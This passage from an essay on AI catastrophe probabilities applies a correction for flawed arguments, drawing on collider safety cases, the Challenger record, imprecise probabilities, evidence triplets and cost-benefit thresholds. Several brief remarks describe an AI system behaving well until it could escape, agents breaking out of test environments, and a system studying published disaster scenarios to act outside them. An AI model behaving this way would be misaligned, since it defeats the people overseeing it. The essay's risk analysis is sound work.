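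Checking an argument makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. In the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a blog post about collider risk, one reader cites research on human error in which people rarely made fewer than one mistake per 200 statements or actions, and checking caught about 80 percent of them. At those rates, one check would leave one mistake per 1,000 and a second would leave one per 5,000, provided the second checker doesn't overlook the same things as the first.

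### The collider cases

Ord and colleagues developed the argument with particle colliders in mind. One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, was that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists calculated in 1999 that the probability was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their paper needed about 30 steps to get there. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

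1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.3%,

which is about 1.5 million times the calculated risk.

The safety case did turn out to have a flaw that the experts had missed. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so we would see a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and still concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year.

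Johnson describes how the argument about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the new collider could. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, concluded that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned further work, which the physicists Giddings and Mangano published in 2008.

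Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign that the physicists had decided on the answer first. He notes that every member of CERN's safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and that one of the physicists involved later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". The pattern could also mean that the physicists had good general reasons to expect safety and took several attempts to state them properly. Either way, published arguments for the collider's safety failed or lost support at least twice within five years. This doesn't mean the collider is dangerous, but it makes it hard to claim that only 1 in 1,000 arguments of this sort is flawed.

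Ord gave another reason for doubt in an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. Physicists already know that their theories are incomplete for tiny, extremely dense objects, because relativity and quantum mechanics conflict there. CERN was building the collider to learn more about such conditions, but its safety calculations had to assume some of the answers.

Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth at the time, the probability that the collider destroys the planet must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no argument that established this, so they wanted more analysis before the collider started.

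Public statements from CERN were more confident than that. According to Johnson, officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero instead of very small. In a talk, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^−40, but this was the chance that a certain kind of star would have survived so long if dangerous black holes were possible, not the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth. The figure measures the strength of one piece of evidence, assuming the astrophysics is right.

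### What the correction does to 0.01 percent

Suppose that someone reaches 0.01 percent from LeCun's reasons and trusts the argument 90 percent. If the argument is wrong, they would put the risk of a strong rogue event at 5 percent. Their overall probability should then be

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%.

That is 51 times the limit in the running example, and about 98 percent of it comes from the case in which the argument is wrong. Improving the argument's own figure wouldn't help. Even if a sound argument implied no risk at all, the second term alone would have to stay below 0.01 percent, so the chance of a flaw would have to be below

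0.01% / 5% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

The 5 percent is only an example, so it is worth trying other values, including the survey and tournament medians:

| Risk if the argument fails | Highest chance of a flaw that keeps the total below 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2.6% |
| 3% (AI experts in the tournament) | 0.33% |
| 10% (AI researchers) | 0.1% |

The medians are only stand-ins, since none of them estimates the probability of exactly a strong rogue event. They may also be too low for this purpose. Many of the superforecasters presumably reached 0.38 percent partly because they found reasons like LeCun's convincing, and anyone who learned that those reasons were wrong should raise their estimate.

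Putting the chance of a flaw below 1 in 500 is hard to defend here. The collider physicists had equations and decades of observations, and other physicists checked their papers for mistakes. The case for 0.01 percent rests on expectations about how people will design machines that nobody has designed yet. Most AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least 1 percent, so they evidently don't find those expectations conclusive. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks whether people who dismiss the risk have made a realistic estimate of the chance that they are wrong. To defend the running example, they would need to make that estimate and find that the chance is tiny.

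### The Shuttle, reactors and a bomb

Official estimates in other fields show how large the error can be when an argument fails. Price recounts that after the Space Shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

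The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 39 percent. The actual rate of loss was about 1 in 68, nearly 1,500 times the rate management had aimed for.

Nobody needed to side with the engineers to see that 1 in 100,000 was unsafe to rely on. Someone who gave them only a 1 percent chance of being right, and management 99 percent, should have put the risk at

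0.99 × 0.001% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.011%,

or about 1 in 9,000. People inside the program also knew where it was weak. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months before *Challenger* exploded. The day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold for the seals. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, but gave in under pressure from NASA.

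The record for nuclear reactors is less one-sided. In 1975 a large study for the US government put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At the study's rate, we would expect fewer than one. But Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study didn't cover, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead of cores, the chance of three or more at the study's rate is about 4 percent. The estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of four to seven, but that is a far smaller error than NASA's.

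Physicists can be badly wrong too, even in a mature science and when they know that lives depend on the answer. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. Ord and colleagues report that its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the large contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Because the designers predicted a yield and not a probability, their error can't be scored the way a probability estimate can.

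These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often official estimates fail. Commenters on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* suggest counting how many past warnings by small groups of experts came true. One of them replies that the count is bound to be zero for warnings about the destruction of the whole Earth.

### Near certainty of catastrophe

The correction applies equally to people who are almost sure of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In their view, training doesn't let developers choose what goals a system ends up with, and people couldn't defeat a system much more capable than themselves and wouldn't get a second attempt.

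Suppose that an argument of this kind, if sound, makes catastrophe 99.99 percent likely, the figure that Axios gives for Yampolskiy. Someone who trusts it 90 percent, and would otherwise put the risk at 20 percent, should believe

0.9 × 99.99% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 92%.

That is still very high, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from 0.01 percent to 8 percent. To stay at 99.99 percent, they could allow at most a 1 in 8,000 chance that the argument is flawed, even if a sound argument made catastrophe certain. This is stricter than the 1 in 500 for the running example.

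Defenders of near certainty could answer that their view doesn't depend on one argument. Soares, for instance, lists several things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, so being wrong about one of them wouldn't change his conclusion. This is a good answer if the mistakes are unrelated. But if ordinary training reliably produces systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, several of the reasons for pessimism would fail together.

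Election forecasts show the same problem with much lower stakes. Just before the 2016 US election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* explained why its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98 to 99 percent chance of winning. A more conservative assumption lowered this to about 95 percent, and the article warned that probabilities above 90 percent are difficult to estimate. FiveThirtyEight, a rival forecaster, gave her 60 to 70 percent. Clinton lost. *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020) listed reasons to doubt its authors' own forecast, including the poor calibration of their earlier state forecasts and the lower figures from everyone else. Biden won, but a win was also likely if his chance was only 85 percent.

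Forecasters can avoid some confusion by giving two numbers. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a credence "by my lights", based on one's own reading of the evidence, from a credence "all things considered", which also allows for other people's views. Hinton has given both, with above 50 percent as the first and 10 to 20 percent as the second. According to the essay, the first kind is usually more helpful to publish, because readers who combine several people's adjusted numbers would count the same opinions more than once. A published 0.01 or 99.99 percent may well be of the first kind, in which case readers still have to adjust it for other people's views.

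### Objections to the correction

The formula's most obvious weakness is the term P(X | not A). Nobody has measured how likely disaster is if a particular argument fails, and a made-up figure such as 5 percent can make a hunch look precise. Ord and colleagues accept that this is the hardest term to estimate. It would be a mistake to treat 0.51 percent as a new estimate of the risk from AI. The formula is more useful in reverse, for working out what someone has to believe to keep a very low number. A defender of the running example can reject the 5 percent, but then has to name another figure and accept the flaw rate it implies.

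A second objection is that the method would give every far-fetched catastrophe a sizeable probability. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* notes that if every minority theory of doom gets 1 in 1,000 because the majority is sometimes wrong, then 1,001 mutually exclusive theories have a total probability above 1. titotal calls a related error humility bias. In titotal's example, an imaginary friend named Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

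Ed's mistake is to treat ignorance as if it were a reason to expect an eruption. The correction doesn't require that. It requires an estimate of what we would believe if the scientists' argument failed, and for Yellowstone we would still know that such eruptions are extremely rare. Say that we trust the geologists 99 percent and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1 percent. The total is

0.99 × 0.007% + 0.01 × 0.1% ≈ 0.008%,

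so the official figure barely changes. For AI, the fallback is higher because there is a specific mechanism by which disaster could happen and many well-informed people take it seriously. If they turn out to be wrong about the mechanism, the fallback should come down.

Ord and colleagues discuss an extreme version of the objection, that their argument might seem to imply we should never drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also think some tiny probabilities can be trusted. Lottery organizers routinely calculate chances below one in a million, and they are right to trust them because the process is simple and they have seen it work.

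Philosophers call a similar worry Pascal's mugging, after a case in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Price accepts that this is a reasonable concern in general, and thinks we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he considers it irrelevant to AI, because many of the probabilities experts give are far from minute. The estimates in the surveys are also far from minute. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks the real probability is minute, because they already dispute these estimates.

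The correction might also be wrong itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we should simply take a stated 0.01 percent at face value, and a 10 percent chance that we should correct it to 0.51 percent. The result is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.51% ≈ 0.06%,

six times the limit. Even someone who thinks that Ord and colleagues are probably mistaken can't ignore them.

### When several arguments can restore a low number

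A single argument can't easily support a very low probability, but several can if each is enough by itself and they don't fail together. Suppose there are three arguments, any one of which would rule out the disaster if it were sound, and each has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 percent. If the risk of disaster in that case is 5 percent, the total risk is 0.005 percent, which is within the limit.

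Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for the Large Hadron Collider's safety, each meant to cover the chance that the earlier ones were wrong. They first showed that several different physical theories all imply that tiny black holes decay. If those theories are wrong and the black holes are stable, cosmic rays should have been making them in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. These black holes would move much faster than some made by the collider and might pass through the planet, but only if they lost their electric charge, and the known ways of losing it would probably make them decay too. If this reasoning also fails, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers see many old white dwarfs. Ord and colleagues consider the combined argument significantly stronger than any of its parts.

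An exchange between readers of *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* shows why the extra layers matter. One reader was prepared to make a million statements as confidently as "The LHC will not destroy the world", because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. Another pointed out that black holes made by cosmic rays could pass harmlessly through the Earth. The first reader hadn't known that and agreed it made sense. A single reply had undermined an argument that seemed to justify one-in-a-million confidence, though the stars still provided a reason to think the collider safe.

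titotal gives an example at exactly 0.01 percent. A forum post had claimed that it would be overconfident to put the chance of somebody deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal disagrees, because hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, dozens or even hundreds would have to cooperate, and hitting a planet is much harder than missing it. These reasons have little to do with each other. If murderous people turned out to be more common than we think, orbits would be no easier to calculate.

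LeCun also has more than one reason: the off switch, people's refusal to build unsafe designs, and the gradual progress that made jet engines reliable. But all three depend on people noticing the danger in time. If a system behaved well until it could escape, nobody would have cause to use the switch or reject the design, and engineers would have no small failures to learn from. The three reasons may therefore be correlated, like the premises in Carlsmith's chain. If the first has a 10 percent chance of failing, the second a 40 percent chance given that failure, and the third a 60 percent chance given both, the chance that all three fail is 2.4 percent. With a 5 percent risk in that case, the total is 0.12 percent, 12 times the limit. And 5 percent may be too low if nobody has noticed the danger.

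To lower the number, a defender of the running example would need a reason that holds even if people notice nothing. One possible reason is that an AI system couldn't survive without people to run power stations and replace broken hardware. That might hold for a while, but it gets weaker as robots improve, and the claim has no end date.

Ord and colleagues recommend further ways to reduce the chance of a flaw. Other people can repeat the calculations independently. One team can try to show that a danger exists while another tries to assess it neutrally, and the two can criticize each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. For AI, this would mean predicting how often agents break out of test environments, how far they get and how quickly people catch them. Forecasters could make such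 predictions now and check them against incidents over the next few years, though the comparison with jet engines is too loose to produce any.

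## Reporting and using a probability that cannot be pinned down

The corrections in the previous section all needed a further probability, the risk of disaster if an argument is wrong, which nobody has measured. Some economists and philosophers think no single number is right in such cases, however careful the forecaster is. People still have to report what they know, and governments have to decide what to do.

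### The argument from deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI is a harder case because people can't complete the list. The paper contrasts AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it.

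For strong rogue events, the argument goes as follows:

1. Whether people lose control for good depends on how engineers design future systems, which institutions oversee them, and how people react to early failures.
2. Nobody knows these things yet, and some of the possibilities haven't occurred to anyone.
3. Several models of the future therefore fit today's evidence, and they give very different probabilities.
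4. A forecaster who reports one figure has to pick a model or decide how much weight each one deserves, and the evidence doesn't settle that choice.
5. A precise figure therefore mostly reports the forecaster's assumptions.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are roughly what we would expect if this argument is right. Twelve people read the same document and gave totals that differed by a factor of almost four million. But the third step is easy to overstate, because models can all fit the evidence without fitting it equally well. For example, a model in which useful agents never get around their limits looks much less plausible since July 2026. The argument is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but some figures are still more reasonable than others.

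Carpenter and colleagues also write that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. This seems too strong for the overall probability, because a strong rogue event either happens at some point or doesn't, and those two possibilities cover every route, including ones nobody has imagined. The missing routes are a problem for someone who estimates the total by adding up routes one at a time. A car owner can estimate the chance of a breakdown this year without listing every part that could fail, though the owner has the records of other cars to go by.

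### Ranges instead of numbers

Knight's contemporary John Maynard Keynes denied that every probability can be given a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Later researchers turned this idea into a mathematical theory that represents a person's belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee that as a whole represents one person's beliefs. Each member has precise probabilities and updates them in the ordinary way when new evidence arrives.

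Suppose the members of such a committee put the probability of a strong rogue event at 0.01, 1 and 20 percent. Someone with these beliefs can't assert the running example, that the probability is below 0.01 percent, because every member, including the most worried, would have to put it that low, and none does. Asserting a probability of 99.99 percent would likewise require even the least worried member to put it that high.

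More evidence doesn't always narrow the range. If an incident occurs that is ten times as likely when a strong rogue event is coming as when none is, every member's odds go up tenfold, and the three estimates become 0.1, 9 and 71 percent. All three are higher than before, but they are further apart in percentage points. It would take a lot of evidence pointing the same way to bring all of them close to zero or 100 percent.

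The usual case for ranges comes from an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. Many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If r, b and y are their probabilities for the three colors, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires

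b + y > r + y, so b > r.

No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. A committee can fit them, because its members all give red a probability of exactly 1/3 but give blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and the person prefers the bets with known odds. Other researchers suspect that people who choose this way are just wary of being cheated, since whoever offers the bet might have tampered with the urn.

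Even if it is reasonable to avoid unknown odds, it isn't obvious what that means for AI. Someone who avoids them could oppose building a system of unknown danger, or oppose an expensive safety policy with unknown benefits.

Critics reply that people with ranges can turn down a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who is offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60 percent and B is worth taking above 40 percent. But if someone's committee ranges from 10 to 90 percent, one member expects to lose money on A and another expects to lose money on B, so many proposed decision rules allow that person to refuse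 both. A rule could require them to take B if they have already turned down A, but Elga finds it odd that a past decision should change what B is worth.

Ranges can also mean different things. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished between people who have a definite opinion but can't quite put a number on it and people whose evidence doesn't support any definite opinion. Shane Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" could be either. The first kind of range might shrink if Legg thought about it longer, while the second would shrink only if somebody learned more about AI. A range in a survey report usually shows how much different people disagree.

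The same entry describes a way to tell whether someone is undecided between two options or thinks they are equally good. Suppose an official can't choose between two AI policies, and one of them then becomes slightly cheaper. An official who thought they were equally good would now choose the cheaper one, so an official who still can't choose is undecided. An undecided official has no precise probability to report and will make one up if a consultant insists on it.

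### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief that change with evidence, and most of them see no difficulty in giving one for AI. Scott Alexander defends this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability describes only the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them, as with the tested and untested coins that both had a 50 percent chance of heads. People can ask separately how much evidence there is.

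Alexander also argues that words are worse than numbers for stating probabilities, because the same phrase can cover very different ones. An expert might use "very unlikely" both for people reaching Pluto by 2050 and for people reaching the Andromeda Galaxy, which would take entirely new physics. Readers likewise can't tell how low a danger is when AI companies call it "very low." Alexander defends numbers against the complaint that they give a false impression of precision by replying that the digits carry information. Studies find that when superforecasters say 23 percent, the event happens closer to 23 percent of the time than to 20 percent.

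That finding comes from questions with known answers, so it can't justify extra digits in an estimate of the probability of extinction. Alexander accepts that people should treat their probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about elections or Mars landings, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a tentative opinion.

Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Most people find this absurd, he thinks, because they do know something about it. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own estimate is 20 percent by 2100.

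The 50 percent depends on dividing the possibilities into two. Someone equally ignorant who considered three outcomes, such as people keeping control, losing it for a while and losing it for good, would presumably give each a third. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't determine a single probability. This does little to weaken Alexander's main argument, since nobody thinking about AI is completely ignorant, but it matters for anyone who wants a formula that turns ignorance into a probability.

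Defenders of numerical estimates also argue that people can't avoid having a credence, because their decisions imply one. A government that refuses to spend money on preventing a danger is acting as if the danger were unlikely, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. If officials write the figure down, other people can ask why it isn't ten times higher.

This is right about criticism, but a decision reveals much less than a stated probability does. It shows only whether the person's credence is above or below the level at which they would have decided differently, and only if they decide by weighing costs against benefits. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends a different method, in which people propose several options, criticize them, and choose the one that best survives criticism. The two methods may not differ much in practice, because one obvious criticism of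 a safety measure is that it costs too much for such an unlikely danger, and nobody can judge that criticism without some idea of how unlikely the danger is.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A forecaster could also keep giving a probability but report separately how much evidence there is for and against the outcome. Lohn (2026) proposes this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. He illustrates it with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. We know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, since we know only two are blank, and he calls this 4/6 the Plausibility.

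Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is everything that the evidence doesn't rule out, C + I. To get a probability, he leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N).

The idea comes from a mathematical theory of evidence, and a standard example is a witness in court. Suppose Mrs. Peacock is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80 percent Belief in his guilt, but the other 20 percent isn't evidence of his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence either way.

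An analyst can discount an expert in the same way. Suppose an expert claims to know everything relevant and puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, or [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers this expert 30 percent reliable would change the triplet to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The ratio still gives 20 percent, but Plausibility rises from 20 to 76 percent because 0.7 of the triplet is now ignorance.

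Lohn shows that two groups can give very different probabilities even if they see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. He takes the sceptics' 0.1 percent and the worried experts' 25 percent from the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and invents a triplet for each group. The last column of the table applies his method to the running example, for someone who thinks they are missing half of the relevant evidence. The bottom row adds a step to his method by counting half of the ignorance towards catastrophe.

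| | Sceptics | Worried experts | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Evidence against | 49.95% | 0.15% | 49.995% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% | 50% |
| Probability by Lohn's ratio | 0.1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| Plausibility | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Probability if ignorance is split evenly | 25% | 50% | 25% |

With these triplets, the groups agree completely about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Using the ratio, one group's probability is 250 times the other's, but splitting the ignorance evenly makes it only twice as high. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn doubts that their real ones looked like this. The worried experts started from past extinctions, so they probably saw stronger evidence for catastrophe than the sceptics did.

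The running example gives 0.01 percent or 25 percent, depending on how we treat the missing evidence. The ratio assumes that the missing evidence would divide like the evidence we have. That is fair for a die if the same person engraved all six sides. For AI, it means assuming that whatever we have yet to learn about future systems will be exactly as reassuring as what we already know. The even split has the same weakness as saying 50 percent out of ignorance, and it would assign 25 percent to almost any half-investigated danger.

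It is better to say openly how likely catastrophe would be in the part we know nothing about. If we call this probability q, the total for the running example is

0.005% + 50% × q.

With q at 1 percent, the total is about 0.5 percent, or 50 times the limit. To keep the total below 0.01 percent, q must be below 0.01 percent. This is nearly the same calculation as the correction for a flawed argument, with ignorance in place of the flaw. A defender of the running example must claim either that almost nothing relevant is missing or that the missing part is almost perfectly safe.

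An estimate of 99.99 percent is no easier to defend. The ratio gives that figure for the triplet [0.49995, 0.00005, 0.5], but the Belief is only 50 percent. Someone who reports 99.99 percent on this basis assumes that what they don't know is as bad as what they do know.

The method runs into more trouble when an analyst combines several experts' estimates. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, the chance that neither expert's evidence holds is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 percent, so the combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and the result depends on the rule for handling contradictions. Dempster's rule throws out the contradictory combinations and rescales what remains, which gives 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance,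 which gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. These rules all assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends another rule, which gives a result close to an average.

Dempster's rule can produce even stranger results. In a medical example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99 percent sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule makes it certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

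Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts who guess at the strength of evidence are still trying to quantify something unknowable, and that they have had less practice at this than at guessing probabilities. He aims for clearer communication more than accuracy. He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

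Those questions seem useful even to someone who never computes a triplet, because the answers show what people disagree about. Publishing the Plausibility figure is riskier. A newspaper could easily misreport "50 percent plausible" as a 50 percent chance of doom. Lohn expects some of these figures to be alarmingly high and thinks they might motivate stronger policies. But any danger that nobody has looked into, even a silly one, has a Plausibility near 100 percent, so a high figure may only be a reason to investigate.

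### Writing disasters down and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to reduce the number of possibilities nobody has thought of. They base it on a request that an American terrorism insurance program sends to insurers. The request describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and a radioactive material that the wind carries northeast. The insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario is specific enough for them to make the estimate.

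For AI, the procedure would work like this:

1. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with the actions that lead to it and the points at which somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The organizer combines these figures with those from earlier stories and from real incidents, then publishes the story and the new total.
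4. The team writes another story, and the process starts again.

The total is an expected loss per year. If the underwriters expect a story to happen once in 1,000 years and put the damage at $2 trillion, it adds $2 billion a year. An analyst who looks only at past incidents would leave that loss out. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for the belief that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

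Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, because a frightening story can seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. An underwriter who didn't help write it can more easily put its frequency near zero. This won't help if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process could then raise false alarms.

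Carpenter and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which analysts who skip this exercise underestimate the risk. But this result follows almost directly from assuming that such analysts miss some of the imagined risks and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Underwriters have long records of claims for fires and hurricanes but none for AI systems that escape control, so their errors could easily all go in one direction. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the exercise is useful is to try it.

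The method could disprove the running example but never confirm it. Suppose the underwriters had good reasons to put each of 20 separate stories at 0.001 percent. If no two of the stories could both come true, the total would be at least 0.02 percent, and the running example would be false. But if every story came out near zero, the total could still be above 0.01 percent, because the stories leave out disasters nobody has imagined. A total of 0.02 percent would also need careful checking, because slight overestimates add up. Each story also has to stand for a whole class of events. The chance of a particular radioactive bomb at a particular street corner is practically zero, but the chance of a radioactive bomb in some city could be much higher.

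The writers may prefer dramatic stories, or ones that resemble what they have already seen. In the basic model, disasters also arrive independently, but real ones may cluster after somebody discovers a new method of attack. Carpenter and colleagues mention a problem that hurricane insurers don't have. A system that works against people could read the published stories and do something that isn't in them. Some stories would therefore have to stay secret, which would make it harder for companies and governments to learn from each other.

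The stories might be more useful for finding places to intervene than for estimating probabilities. In one of them, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison and then needs a laboratory to make it. An intervention could target the request to the AI or access to the laboratory. If an intervention is cheap enough, it may be worth having whether the underwriters put the probability at 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

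### When the exact number matters

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost L dollars, that its probability is p, and that a safety measure costing K dollars would reduce this probability by a fraction r. The measure is worth its cost, on average, if

p × r × L > K, or p > K / (r × L).

The next table uses a loss of $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and a measure that halves the risk. It shows how high the probability must be for the measure to be worth its cost, and whether the measure is worth it at the running example's 0.01 percent and at three of the survey and tournament medians. Those medians are for somewhat different events, so they only show the general size of the disagreement.

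| Cost of the measure | Pays above | At 0.01% | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.002% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $1 trillion | 2% | no | no | yes | yes |
| $10 trillion | 20% | no | no | no | no |

People whose probability estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 should still agree to buy the cheapest measure and refuse the most expensive one. Someone who accepts a probability of 0.01 percent should expect the billion-dollar measure to save $5 billion. An official who rejects that measure because the probability is unknown is acting as if the probability were below 0.002 percent, a fifth of the limit in the running example.

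Whether a government should buy the trillion-dollar measure depends on whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right. Suppose the risk is either 0.01 or 10 percent and each is equally likely. The average is about 5 percent, so the government should buy the measure, for an average gain of about $1.5 trillion. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would buy the measure only if the risk was 10 percent, and its average gain would be $2 trillion. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to about $500 billion. The same research would be worth nothing for the billion-dollar measure, which the government should buy in either case.

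A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset*, a forum essay, goes further and imagines a decision-maker who hears that some action would halve the odds of a bad outcome. This person wants to halve the odds and doesn't care whether they started at 27.45 percent. That reasoning holds if the action costs almost nothing. The commenter recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that looks for options that do reasonably well under many different assumptions, instead of the best option under one set. The billion-dollar measure is one such option.

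The example optimistically assumes that the measure is certain to work. If there is a 10 percent chance that it halves the risk, and it otherwise does nothing, all the thresholds are ten times higher. The billion-dollar measure is then worth buying only if the risk is above 0.02 percent, and a believer in the running example should refuse it. If the measure is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, it isn't worth buying at any probability. For many proposals, such as a pause in AI development by one country alone, people may know even less about the effect than about the original danger.

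The probability must also cover the same period as the measure. If a measure works for ten years, we need the probability of a disaster that those ten years of protection could prevent. That probability may be much lower than the probability that a disaster ever happens.

Somebody who reports a range needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose the range is 0.01 to 10 percent. A cautious government that prepares for the top of its range would pay up to $5 trillion to halve the risk. A government that spends money only when every figure in its range justifies it would stop at $5 billion. Whether to spend an amount between these depends on the rule, because the evidence can't settle it. People who disagree about the probability will probably also disagree about the rule, so reporting a range may be more honest than reporting a single number without making the decision easier.

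### Whether a guess can justify a costly policy

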